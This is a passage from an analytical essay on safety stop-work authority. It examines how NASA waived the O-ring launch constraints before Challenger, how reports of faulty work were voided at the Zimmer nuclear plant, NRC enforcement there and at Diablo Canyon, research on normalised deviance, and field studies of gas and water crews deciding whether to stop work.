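The same manager, Mulloy, had once enforced a hold. After flight STS-8 in 1983 came back with severe erosion in a nozzle, some people thought that the next shuttle could fly with the nozzles it already had. Mulloy refused. NASA rolled STS-9 back from the launch pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the flight by about two months. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that engineers had by then found the cause and established that the replacement nozzle did not have the same condition. Lindstrom's rule required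 this. A constraint at Marshall could therefore still stop a launch, at least when the fault was severe and could be fixed in weeks. The O-ring problem had no quick fix. In August 1985 a Thiokol supervisor wrote that some of the promising long-term solutions would take several years.

### What senior managers knew

NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the programme manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston. The Rogers Commission established that Marshall had not done so. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of the final flight readiness review, did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint either, although letters from their company cited the number of the report that contained it.

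Headquarters knew about the damage. At his review on 2 July 1985, Moore heard about the failed nozzle seal and the higher test pressure, and he considered the matter closed. Nobody mentioned the constraint at that meeting, perhaps because the tracking record dates it to eight days later, but the Rogers Commission found no trace of it in the briefing documents for any later review. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a full history of O-ring erosion and concluded that it was safe to continue flying. The commissioners thought this history was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

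Senior managers had much of the engineering evidence but did not know that Marshall had formally classed it as a reason to stop. Mulloy testified that he had discussed the recurring problem with them without calling it a launch constraint. If they had known about the constraint, they could have asked what had changed since Marshall imposed it.

This is a case of structural secrecy, and much of it came from ordinary efforts to save time. In March 1983, the month of the criticality waiver, the programme office in Houston cut back its reporting rules and stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends. The official who proposed the change later said it was meant to streamline the system. The reviews also condensed information at each step. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage included a warning about cold weather, but by the time it reached headquarters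 it had become a single chart that didn't mention temperature. Mulloy explained that somebody had to summarise because the top-level reviews generally lasted four hours.

### How the problem report came to be closed

By December 1985 the O-ring reports had been open for months, and Marshall wanted fewer old problems on its list. Russell understood that the centre's director of engineering had asked Thiokol to close the reports. He listed 17 reasons to close them, including test results, future test plans and the work of a special task force. His colleague Allan McDonald sent the closure request to Wear on 10 December, but acknowledged that a full solution was some time away.

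Marshall's tracking system recorded the request on 18 December. On 24 December Wear complained to Thiokol that 20 problems were open, that the company had closed only one in six months, and that "our closure record is very poor". He later testified that he had wanted faster solutions. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger launched, an entry on the O-ring reports read "problem is considered closed".

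Mulloy and Wear told the Rogers Commission that the closure entries were errors. They had decided to keep the problem in the system, but Wear never answered McDonald's letter asking to close it, and the staff who ran the system treated the request as a closure. The entry lacked the project signature that a closure required, but the system now showed no open constraints. A quality representative normally reminded each review of any that were open, so nobody gave that reminder for Challenger, and no one signed a waiver.

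Asked why he had requested closure while engineers were still looking for a fix, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." A better defence was that he and his colleagues were tracking the same problem in the monthly list, the readiness reviews and the task force, and saw no reason to report it three times. Work on the joint would have continued under their proposal. But the list was an independent check, and Wear himself said it was meant to catch things that the project might overlook. Joseph Sutter, another commissioner, suggested that removing the problem from the list could also reduce the pressure on senior managers to help the task force. That October, Robert Ebeling of Thiokol had complained in a memo that began "HELP!" that people were delaying the task force's work "by every possible means".

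The mistaken entry probably made no difference to the launch. Rogers asked Mulloy whether he would have reacted the same way on the eve of the flight if the constraint had still been open, and Mulloy said yes. By January, NASA was treating the constraint as something to present and waive, so an accurate tracking system would most likely have led only to another waiver.

### The joint that had no constraint

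The launch constraint that NASA kept waiving covered the nozzle joint, not the field joint whose failure destroyed Challenger. A separate report tracked erosion in the field joints and listed "none" under "launch constraints". One Marshall document described the constraint as applying to all O-ring anomalies, but the field-joint report never included it.

Marshall had opened that report in February 1984, after gas damaged a field joint on flight 41-B. According to an entry the following month, some erosion might happen again, but it could be no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test. On the basis of this margin of about 5 per cent, the problem was recorded as "not a constraint to future launches".

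Under Lindstrom's rule this conclusion is doubtful. The field joint was an open problem, and his list included both its correct grade and its outdated one, so it was a constraint unless engineers could show that the problem would not occur. According to the entry, erosion might recur. Marshall could have replied that the real problem was a failure to seal, which its tests had ruled out, and the rule does not define "problem" precisely enough to settle the point. But the design had not allowed for any erosion, as Mulloy confirmed to the Rogers Commission. On the more natural reading, the field joint should have been under a constraint for almost two years before the accident.

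Ride asked Mulloy why he had not imposed a launch constraint on the field joint in July 1985, since the nozzle damage had discredited the kind of analysis that also supported that joint. He said that the erosion of a secondary ring was new, whereas the field joint's primary rings had always sealed despite some damage. He also thought that a weaker leak check had caused the nozzle damage, and the field joints already had the stronger check.

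Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had reached the opposite conclusion that month. In a memo of 31 July 1985, he warned that the damage seen in the nozzle joint could also occur in a field joint, where it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Marshall had placed its hold on the nozzle joint, where the worst damage had appeared, but the same damage would have been more dangerous in a field joint because it lacked the nozzle joint's dependable secondary seal.

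Enforcing the nozzle constraint as written would have grounded the shuttles until engineers fixed the nozzle problem, and Challenger would probably not have flown that January. But fixing only the nozzle could have left the field joints as they were, and a later crew might have launched on an equally cold morning. The case is therefore strong evidence that people can keep processing a constraint after it has lost its meaning, but weaker evidence that obeying this one would have prevented the accident.

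### The night before the launch

On 27 January Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had produced some of the worst O-ring damage. In a teleconference that evening the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's management later withdrew the recommendation, although the engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the programme manager in Houston.

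Keel later suggested to Mulloy that a launch constraint had been in force throughout the argument about O-rings. "I didn't think of it in those terms at that time," Mulloy said. Wear argued that the 53°F flight had put cold launches within Marshall's experience. Rogers called this use of "within our data base" slick, because it treated a near-accident as a reason for confidence.

The managers that night compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings, and in that group they saw no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Counting field joints, 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage, as did all 4 flights at 63°F or below. Had temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

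(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. The investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the data, so this overstates the strength of the evidence somewhat. Even so, anyone could have made the comparison before the launch with a list of flights and a pencil. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, said much the same about the general rise in O-ring damage, which he thought "jumps off the page" once someone assembles the figures.

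### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return sixteen days later, killing all seven crew members. NASA learned of the strike early in the flight. According to the investigators' account in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, analysts missed it when they first watched the video but noticed it the next morning, and a team with sharper film confirmed it within an hour.

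NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that this was not true in practice. It also found that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when they had the tools to provide it. In this respect the later practice was worse than Mulloy's. Because his arguments for the waivers relied on a model, test results and a stated margin, Feynman and Keel could find the serious weaknesses in them.

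The investigators also examined waivers of requirements, the adequacy of safety margins and the system for reporting problems, according to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003). They recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick's report for FlightGlobal quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." His objection applies equally to the 1985 launch constraint, which Mulloy both imposed and waived.

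According to the news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board repeatedly noticed parallels with Challenger, including the lack of trend analysis before both accidents. It blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and traced that culture to schedule pressure, years of limited resources and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine. These findings support Vaughan's account but do not test it independently. The investigators knew her theory and examined both accidents for normalised deviance, so they were more likely to notice evidence that fitted it.

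Research on many missions avoids some of the hindsight in accident reports. Robin Dillon, Edward Rogers, Peter Madsen and Catherine Tinsley have studied how NASA recognises near misses, events that could have caused harm but by chance did not. One study co-authored by Madsen, described in Design World, used a database of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. It found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed that the project was important. Madsen explained that people tend to give too much weight to what happened and too little to what could have happened.

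These data cannot show whether reports of anomalies fell before either shuttle accident, because they begin three years after Challenger and exclude crewed flights such as Columbia's. Such counts are also hard to interpret, since a low count could mean fewer faults or less willingness to record them. At Marshall in December 1985, the number of open problems could also have fallen because managers had asked for a reduction.

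## Investigations in nuclear power, medicine, shipping and oil drilling

NASA's O-ring problem remained open in the tracking system until it was mistakenly closed five days before launch. At the William H. Zimmer Nuclear Power Station, a reactor under construction in Moscow, Ohio, some reports of faulty work disappeared before anyone had properly filed them. Federal investigators examined the plant in 1981, after a former inspector complained. Unlike the shuttle investigators, they were not responding to an accident.

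Stop-work authority failed at the Zimmer nuclear plant in three ways. Builders and managers overrode holds without resolving the faults behind them. The quality department, which existed to stop bad work, cancelled its own reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could halt construction altogether, did so only 19 months after it first demanded improvements.

### How a fault report could disappear

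Cincinnati Gas and Electric (CG&E) held the 1972 construction permit. Its contractor, Kaiser, built the plant and also employed the inspectors who checked the work. An inspector who found a fault opened a nonconformance report and called a clerk, who logged it under a control number. Engineers could then rework the item, repair it, reject it or accept it as it was. A review board had to approve any repair or acceptance.

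The quality assurance manager could also void a report. Kaiser's written procedure allowed this only for reports written in error, duplicates, borderline judgements and faults the builders had already corrected, and it required a brief justification. By January 1981 Kaiser had voided about 500 reports, some dating from 1974. An outside engineer who audited the voided reports told the NRC that between a third and a half had been replaced by other reports. The total therefore overstates the number of lost faults. But a third of the reports he reviewed were marked "written in error" without an adequate explanation, and nobody could tell from those files whether the faults had been real.

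In a draft report, NRC investigators traced individual faults from discovery to closure.

| Fault | What Kaiser did with the report | What the investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 124 faulty pipe hangers | Voided it, promising a separate report for each hanger | Improper, because 99 hangers never got one |
| A piece of cooling pipe with no proof of its material | Voided it because "acceptable documentation" had turned up | Improper, because no such documentation existed |
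| A gap in a welded joint on the reactor's support structure | Returned it to the inspector and gave its number to another report | The report never entered the system |
| Faulty welds in a diesel generator room (seven reports) | Marked them "not issued" and returned them | Kaiser had kept no copies |
| A buried weld with no final X-ray | Accepted the weld as it was | Wrong, because the weld needed an X-ray |

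The pipe hangers show how a reasonable promise can turn into an override. Kaiser voided the report in June 1980. The inspection supervisor explained that a redesign was supposed to bring every hanger back for inspection, but managers later decided not to reinspect hangers that the redesign had left unchanged. By February 1981 only 25 of the 124 hangers had new reports. Workers had reworked eight of these hangers, Kaiser had voided the reports on seven more, and the reports on the other ten were still open. The records therefore showed a correction for about 6 per cent of the original hangers. The reason for voiding the original report might have been good in June, but nobody reopened the report when that reason no longer held.

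The faulty welds in the diesel generator room were fixed. An inspector found his reports on them back on his desk, unprocessed, and when he checked the welds again in 1981 they were acceptable. He concluded that someone had used his reports to repair them, though the investigators could see signs of rework on only two of the seven. Fixing the welds was much better than leaving them faulty, but without a record nobody could check how the repairs had been done.

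The buried weld, in a pipe that carried service water, had much better records. The review board accepted it because a form recorded a final X-ray from 1976. The inspection supervisor had seen that the film showed only the first layer of the weld. He refused to agree to the acceptance and said that the crew would have to dig up the pipe. According to him, a construction employee replied that a superior "would never let us dig it up". An independent inspector who worked for an insurance company first rejected the decision, then approved it four days later based on the form and his own notes from 1976. In June 1981 he told the NRC that he had been wrong. He had been reviewing up to 100 films a day in 1976 and could have written the entry by mistake.

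The reason given for this decision was false, and the man who had seen the film had said so before the board closed the report. The decision still had the signatures, stated reason and outside check of a proper waiver, so a manager who audited only for missing signatures would have passed it.

### The tag on the suppression pool

On 3 February 1981 a Kaiser inspector noticed a crooked bolt in a wall plate of the suppression pool, the water that condenses escaping steam in a reactor accident. He told the NRC that when he warned the crew preparing to tighten the plate that he would hang a hold tag on it, they replied "try and stop us". His supervisor told him to hang it. The crew stopped when he did, but as he walked away he heard the tensioning machine start again.

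He then wrote a second report, about the ignored tag. The quality manager called him in with two more senior colleagues. By the inspector's account, the manager said he would void the report because "this is the kind of stuff that causes investigations". One of the colleagues remembered the manager adding that he would have done the same in the crew's position. A few days later, the report's control number belonged to a report on a different subject. Investigators found correction fluid over earlier entries in the log.

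Four employees gave broadly the same account, though one had only heard about the events from others. The other evidence is a suspicious log page. The draft has a conclusion for every fault in the table but none for this incident, so there is no official finding.

The manager argued that inspectors should report hardware faults, and that ignoring a tag was only a "software", or procedural, problem. But a hold tag keeps an item as the inspector found it until someone decides what to do, even if the item might be safe, as this bolt could have been. Once the crew had tightened the plate, an engineer could no longer choose to straighten the bolt first, and correcting it would have meant taking the work apart. Under the manager's rule, ignoring a tag would also matter only if the part later turned out to be bad, so a crew that wanted to finish its shift could gamble on the inspector being wrong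 and would usually get away with it.

### A quality department that cancelled its own stops

The quality manager thought that some inspectors were too strict, and said that disagreements over welding codes were normal. In October 1980 he had reinspected the welds in seven reports written by trainees and voided all seven. An outside laboratory then checked the same welds, agreed with him on four, and found minor discrepancies in the other three that did not meet the code.

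Three errors in seven is too small a sample to measure his judgement, as it is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 10 to 82 per cent. But only the second inspection revealed that the trainees had been right about some of the welds he passed.

After NRC inspectors objected in December 1980 to the voiding of reports, CG&E banned it with a stop-work order. The company lifted the order once Kaiser had tightened its procedure so that only the quality manager could void a report. There was a sound reason for this change, because clerks and a records supervisor who were not qualified to make engineering judgements had also been voiding reports. But it gave sole control to the man whose decisions the former inspector had complained about. He did not need a second signature, and neither did the NASA manager who imposed and waived the O-ring constraint.

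On 14 January 1981 CG&E wrote to him about the voided reports, and its quality manager said he had told him to stop voiding them improperly. In February, the month of the tag incident, he ordered a supervisor to void three more. He admitted to the NRC that these reports were not written in error and that he had broken the procedure. He also said he had voided reports when construction staff asked him to, but had made each decision himself.

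The NRC interviewed 31 current and former Kaiser inspectors and engineers about the reporting system, and 16 alleged irregularities. The NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1981) describes a "widespread breakdown" in quality assurance, including false records and the harassment and intimidation of inspectors. CG&E paid a $200,000 penalty. An inspector who had been harassed for writing reports would have had good reason to write fewer, so even a complete count of the voided reports would miss any faults that inspectors were afraid to record.

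### The regulator's unused power

In May 1981 the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, asked the NRC to suspend Zimmer's construction permit. James Keppler, who ran the NRC's regional office, had already obtained ten commitments from CG&E. The company had agreed to hire more quality staff, separate them from the construction department, reinspect contractors' work and justify every voided report.

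A draft reply prepared for Keppler's signature rejected the request. The NRC's staff reasoned that construction was 95 per cent complete and that stopping it was not the most pressing concern. They wanted to control the remaining work, check what was already built, and keep new work from interfering with those checks. The draft also listed conditions for reconsidering a halt, including evidence that the continuing work was not adequately controlled.

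This decision was defensible because the plant was nearly finished, so halting work would have prevented little new construction, and much of the danger was in existing welds. The draft also included reasons and the circumstances that would change them, which the quality manager's voided reports often lacked. The risk was that work would continue even if inspectors found that those circumstances had arisen.

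In an inspection that began in late 1981, they found that inadequately qualified people were approving quality procedures. In 1982 they found clerks doing work that required welding engineers, and unauthorised changes to quality records. About 100 welders had to requalify. Kaiser had also used an internal memo to control some work, which bypassed the independent inspector. CG&E issued several stop-work orders of its own that autumn, including one on 1 November over procedures it had specifically reviewed after making its commitments in 1981.

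The NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) halted all safety-related construction on 12 November because the commissioners did not have enough evidence that CG&E was building the plant to the required standard or had adequate control of the project.

By 30 September CG&E's programme to check existing work had found about 4,200 nonconformances, and the company had not yet decided what to do about roughly 3,400 (81 per cent) of them. Workers were also redoing about 70 per cent of the structural welds before engineers had finished checking the steel, so they could be putting new metal over parts that would later have to be removed. The NRC therefore stopped the repairs as well.

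### Who could restart the work

CG&E first had to hire an independent organisation, acceptable to the NRC's regional administrator, to review its management of the project. The reviewers had to compare at least four arrangements, from strengthening CG&E's existing team to putting outsiders in charge of construction and quality. They had to send their drafts to the NRC and CG&E at the same time, which would have made it difficult for CG&E to get criticism softened before the NRC saw it.

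Once the regional administrator had approved a new management plan, CG&E would have to produce a plan for verifying the existing construction, including an audit by people who had not done the work. It could propose how to continue building only after that. The regional administrator would have to confirm in writing that there was reasonable assurance the work would meet the rules. He could also allow particular activities to restart earlier, which let the NRC avoid delaying harmless work.

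Two of the five commissioners dissented. John Ahearne agreed with the changes but did not want them to take effect immediately. Thomas Roberts disagreed more broadly, and his objections were serious:

- CG&E had recently reorganised its management, and the new structure had hardly had time to work.
- The programme for checking old construction was successfully finding faults, as Keppler himself had acknowledged.
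- CG&E had shown that it would stop bad work by issuing its own stop-work orders.
- Most of the NRC's inspection findings that arose from that checking programme concerned administration or procedures, not actual errors in materials or construction.
- The company had offered two days earlier to bring in new project management, stop the repairs and accept an independent review.

Roberts was right that the order did not identify an immediate danger to the public. Zimmer had no licence to operate, so a bad weld could not yet cause a nuclear accident. Roberts's distinction between procedural and material faults is weaker, partly because the majority listed both. Their list included about 2,400 feet of small pipe with questionable heat treatment and supports of unknown quality for the control rod system. Also, where a crew has buried a weld, a reliable record may be the only evidence that it is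 sound, so a procedural failure can leave engineers unable to tell whether the weld has a material fault.

CG&E's last-minute offer contained most of what the NRC ordered. The main difference was that CG&E could have ended a voluntary halt once it decided it had done enough, whereas under the order it needed the NRC's agreement.

In January 1984 Zimmer's owners announced that they would stop work on it as a nuclear plant and try to convert it to burn coal, according to Cincinnati Gas & Electric's *Motion for Withdrawal of Application*. Zimmer never became a nuclear power station, so nobody found out how many of the questionable parts would have failed in service.

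### A faster stop at Diablo Canyon

The NRC acted much more quickly in California. On 22 September 1981 its staff licensed Pacific Gas and Electric to load fuel at Diablo Canyon and test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power. Within days the company found an error in the earthquake design of some equipment and piping. It reported the error and promised not to load fuel. More errors turned up, and NRC inspectors found weaknesses in how the company exchanged design information with an engineering contractor. On 19 November the commissioners suspended the licence.

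To meet the terms for release, Pacific Gas and Electric had to pay for an independent check of earthquake-related design work, starting with contracts from before June 1978. The checkers had to trace how information passed between the design teams and repeat a suitable number of sample calculations, with rules for checking more if they found problems. They also had to report the basic cause of each design error, its significance and its effect on the plant. The company had to submit a schedule for any changes. If it wanted to postpone some of them until after loading fuel, it had to explain why it was safe to go ahead. Together, these documents would record how the problems were resolved.

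Roberts dissented here too. He thought a formal suspension was unnecessary because there was no fuel in the reactor and the company had already promised in writing to wait. This stop may have been easier to impose than the one at Zimmer because the fuel loading that the NRC forbade had not begun, whereas a halt at Zimmer would interrupt a construction project that was 95 per cent complete. Another possible reason is that the errors at Diablo Canyon were easier to define than a general breakdown in quality control. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but both cases fit the shuttle record, in which NASA stopped for clear faults and kept flying with ambiguous ones.

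In December 1981, Keppler (1981) sent the Diablo Canyon order to the companies building or running reactors in his region, including CG&E. Zimmer's owners therefore had an example of a hold with demanding release conditions 11 months before they received one themselves.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to accidents and everyday work in many other industries. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023), Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues searched four academic databases in February 2021 and selected 33 papers from an initial 147. Fourteen of these concern healthcare and four concern oil and gas. The others cover rail, aviation, firefighting, chemical plants and similar industries, and none has shipping as its stated sector.

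Of the studies in the review, one of trains by Naweed, Rainbird and Dance is the closest to a case of overriding a hold. They found that drivers had gradually reinterpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal without permission. Rail workers also said they were more inclined to take shortcuts when running late. A stop signal is as explicit as a hold tag, so this case supports the idea that people can come to reinterpret a stop while still believing that they respect it.

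Other papers describe departures from general safety procedures that did not involve a specific hold. For example, operators at a chemical plant broke standard procedure to meet rising production targets, and firefighters skipped checks before entering damaged buildings. Experienced pilots reported getting used to the risks of bad weather and took more risks than less experienced colleagues. The oil and gas papers include a study of how altered perceptions contributed to the loss of the Ocean Ranger drilling rig. The medical papers include a case study of a failed British drug trial and several analyses of malpractice claims.

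Sedlar and colleagues used the papers to build a model with seven components. Four describe the organisation: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and the workplace. The other three are people's growing tolerance of risk, the absence of bad consequences, and whether anyone responds to a near miss before harm occurs. In the model, normalised deviance is a cycle that continues until someone intervenes or there is a serious loss.

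One of the model's more surprising claims is that a new safety measure can encourage the deviations it is meant to prevent. Workers may treat a backup as the solution to a known problem and skip the older precaution. At a plant like Zimmer, a builder might take a hold less seriously if he knew that another team would inspect every weld later. This is plausible, but the review identifies it as a theme in three earlier papers, two of them about medicine, and does not estimate how often it happens.

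The model's strength depends on the papers behind it, and Sedlar and colleagues describe the literature as mostly conceptual. They label 13 of the 33 papers conceptual in their table. The breakdown below sorts the rest by their descriptions.

| Type of evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual articles | 13 |
| Case studies of particular failures, sites or industries | 7 |
| Analyses of accidents, incidents or legal claims | 7 |
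| Observation of, or interviews with, people at work | 4 |
| Reviews of other literature | 2 |

The reviewers did not use a tool to assess the quality of these papers. They considered such tools, which assess the validity and reliability of empirical research, inapplicable to conceptual articles and case studies. They relied instead on each paper's appearance in an academic database, which is a very weak test of quality. They could have properly assessed the interview studies and claims analyses, even if they could not assess the essays.

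The 33 papers are also not independent tests of the theory. Many of the original writers started from it, and the reviewers looked for passages about normalised deviance and used the theory to guide their first categories, so it is unsurprising that they found production pressure and a lack of bad consequences. The number of papers that mention production pressure shows that it is a popular explanation, but does not show that it causes people to override holds.

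The review also cites a 2013 analysis by Dillon and her colleagues, the researchers who studied near misses at NASA. They found that reports of problems on shuttle missions fell over time before both accidents. They thought people had probably stopped regarding familiar problems as anomalies, although repairs would produce a similar decline.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

A report about a part is easier to pick out after the part has failed, because investigators know which part to look for. Suppose one of Zimmer's 500 voided reports had concerned a weld that would later burst. A manager who rechecked 20 of those reports at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of including it. After the accident, an investigator would find it almost at once and might reasonably wonder how anyone had missed it.

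The Zimmer case largely avoids this problem because there was no accident to explain. The investigators judged the reports by whether Kaiser had followed its own rules and whether the records supported its decisions. An engineer could have applied both tests on the day Kaiser voided a report. But the investigators were following up allegations and examined a selected group of 20 reports, so the proportion of bad decisions among those 20 is not a reliable estimate for all 500.

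Another gap in accident investigations is that few people investigate organisations that override their holds without having an accident. Suppose investigators study ten accidents at industrial sites and find routine overriding at eight. This is weaker evidence that overrides are dangerous than it seems, because the same result could come from either of two groups of 1,000 sites.

| | Sites that override | Accidents there | Sites that do not | Accidents there |
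|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding makes no difference | 800 | 8 | 200 | 2 |
| Overriding makes an accident 16 times as likely | 200 | 8 | 800 | 2 |

In the first group, 1 per cent of sites have an accident, whether or not they override holds. In the second, 4 per cent of the sites that override holds have an accident, compared with 0.25 per cent of the others. The investigators would read the same ten reports in both cases. To tell the groups apart, they would need to know how common overriding is at sites where nothing went wrong.

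Sedlar and colleagues' table describes 33 papers, and none of the descriptions mentions such a comparison. The review also excluded 20 papers because their full text was unavailable, as well as studies outside high-risk industries, which probably narrowed the evidence further. Organisations in lower-risk settings might have relaxed their rules with less serious results.

Case investigations are still good evidence of how a hold fails. The buried weld at Zimmer shows that an independent check can fail when the checker relies on the record he is supposed to check. One well-documented example is enough to establish this, and a company can look for the same weakness in its own procedures. Learning how often it happens or how much harm it causes would take a different kind of study.

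The NRC was well placed to compare Zimmer with plants that had attracted no complaints. Every plant under construction had to keep nonconformance reports, and the agency had inspectors who could examine them. It could have drawn the same number of voided reports at random from Zimmer and from the other plants, then sent an outside laboratory to check the parts, as happened with the seven trainees' reports. If the other plants had voided just as many reports of genuine faults, Zimmer would have been unusual mainly because someone complained.

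## Field studies of workers deciding whether to stop

Two studies by researchers at Griffith University in Australia looked at everyday work rather than accidents. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) asked gas workers what makes it easier or harder to halt an unsafe job. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a researcher rode along with crews repairing water pipes. The gas workers said stopping was sometimes difficult, while the water crews stopped so often that they hardly thought about it.

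### What the gas workers said

Many companies set out stop-work authority in a document, often called an "Authority to Stop an Unsafe Task". Weber and colleagues held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry to learn why people stop work, what hinders or helps them, and what form a stop takes.

The researchers concluded that the decision to stop depends on procedural, social, technical and other circumstances as well as the worker's own willingness. Written rules helped because a worker could give the rule as the reason for stopping instead of relying on personal judgement. A breach of procedure could also be grounds for telling someone else to stop. Workers worried about how others would respond, disagreed with colleagues about the risk, and doubted whether others would find them credible. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier,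 and experience and job security also affected the decision.

Suppose a temporary worker thinks a hose fitting looks worn, and a driver who has used it for months says it is fine. They have the same written authority to stop work, but the temporary worker has less experience to cite and risks more by arguing.

### Three months with water repair crews

Jop Havinga spent three months inside a water company studying how its safety management system influenced frontline work. He had not planned to study decisions to stop work. In a 2021 interview on the podcast The Safety of Work (*How are stop work decisions made?*), he said he overheard two fairly new operators discussing how often they should stop. One had learned not to do noisy jobs at night and to leave some big jobs to the next crew. Havinga then realised that he had already been watching crews stop work.

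Most of the evidence comes from six maintenance crews, ten operators in total. Some crews were a single plumber with a truck, who mainly fixed small leaks. Others paired a plumber with an excavator driver to repair bursts in deeper pipes. Schedulers sent them to each job, often based on a vague report from a member of the public. Havinga sat in the passenger seat, watched the work and asked questions between jobs. He also interviewed supervisors, managers and safety advisers.

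Havinga and colleagues counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with the usual crew. This definition is much broader than stop-work authority in offshore law, which requires an imminent danger. For example, it includes a plumber handing over a leak because his shift is about to end.

By this definition, stopping was routine. The lone plumbers handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and work stopped at least once on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Crews gave a job back because it needed different tools, more people or more time than they had, or because it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators also mentioned fatigue and faults they could not diagnose. They saw stopping as a decision about how best to get the job done. Many of the stops would still have made the work safer,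 since a tired plumber with the wrong tools is more likely to get hurt.

Stopping was easy partly because crews didn't have to argue for it. The crew told the schedulers what the job needed, and the schedulers sent someone else. For some vaguely described faults, crews and schedulers expected the first crew to hand the job back before that crew had arrived. One operator dismissed the slogan "zero harm" as a motto but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Operators also knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not been punished.

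Several things pushed crews to carry on:

- A fault had cut off a customer's water.
- The crew had already dug a hole, which would be dangerous to leave open and wasteful to refill.
- The job was urgent and no other crew was free.
- Someone would have to make a second trip, which would put more pressure on colleagues.

Crews at the most remote depot mentioned the second trip most often because they were more likely to hear what had happened to a job they had handed back. They could see the drawbacks of a stop, but nobody could show them an injury it had prevented.

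### When the next crew would face the same problem

Before starting a hazardous activity, crews had to mark each safety measure on a company checklist as present. If they could not meet a requirement, they were supposed to cancel the job or get special permission. All but one crew told Havinga that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained an item they considered impossible. They generally did the job anyway. Some ticked the item, some left it blank and some put a cross beside it.

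Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. An operator found that a repair was inside a rail corridor, where the rules required a railway observer. He called the schedulers and his supervisor to say he needed one. He had not opened the checklist, but he knew the requirement and knew the company could meet it.

The difference between this case and the impossible items was whether waiting would improve anything.

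| Situation | What the crew did | Would waiting have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair in a rail corridor without an observer | Handed the job back | Yes, the company could arrange an observer |
| Job better suited to a bigger crew | Usually handed it back | Yes, if a bigger crew was free |
| Checklist item that the crew thought nobody could satisfy | Carried on | No, the next crew would have the same tools and rules |
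| Blocked pipe near a house, with older equipment on the truck | Changed the plan to reduce the risk of damage and carried on | Perhaps, because newer equipment could avoid the risky step |

A short calculation makes the crews' reasoning explicit. Let *p*₁ be the chance of serious harm if the crew carries on, *p*₂ the chance when someone does the job later, and *g* the chance of harm in between, for instance from an open hole. If *L* is the loss from an accident and *C* is the cost of a second visit, stopping is worthwhile when

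(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *g*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose carrying on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident, a better-equipped crew would cut this to 1 in 5,000, and leaving the hole open until they arrive adds 1 in 10,000. Stopping then reduces the risk by 7 in 10,000. If a second visit costs $500, the crew should stop if the accident would cause a loss greater than about $714,000, which might be a death or a permanent injury. But if the next crew would face the same risk as the first, stopping increases the total risk by 1 in 10,000, however dangerous the job is.

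This reasoning is weak because it treats the later conditions as fixed. If every crew handed back every job with an impossible checklist item, managers would soon have to change the tools or the checklist. But the first crew to hand back a job would face the delay and the schedulers' questions, while all the crews would share the benefit, so it is unsurprising that each crew carried on. Havinga and colleagues also took the impossible items as a sign that people were not raising and discussing every problem.

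The forms made it harder to discover when a crew could not comply with an item. A manager who saw a tick would think that the safety measure was in place. A blank could mean that the crew forgot the item, thought it irrelevant or could not comply. Neither mark records how the problem was resolved, and a crew that ticks an impossible item every morning also gets used to ticking without checking.

Some of this looks like sensible adaptation. The crews' stops varied with the job, and the operator at the railway could say exactly what he needed. Crews disagreed about which tools counted as "machinery" and who counted as an "authorised person", but they still took similar precautions.

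The daily vehicle inspections look more like erosion. Crews generally thought the inspection items were relevant, but they gave less attention to those that took a long time, needed special knowledge or were hard to act on. One operator estimated that thorough checks of the truck, trailer and excavator could take two hours, a quarter of an eight-hour shift. Crews expected comments from supervisors and schedulers if they lost that much time. They also lacked the skill to judge some parts, and the depots had nowhere to wash a dirty excavator. Production pressure and a badly designed check produced the same behaviour, so an observer could not easily tell how much each contributed. A mechanic could at least have found out what the crews were missing by re-inspecting a random sample of the vehicles.

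### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, it mattered whether others took a worker's concern seriously, and courage was not the main factor in whether people stopped. Both treat handing a job to someone else as a form of stopping, and both found that rules can prompt workers to consider stopping. They differ on how difficult stopping is and how much written rules help once a worker is considering it.

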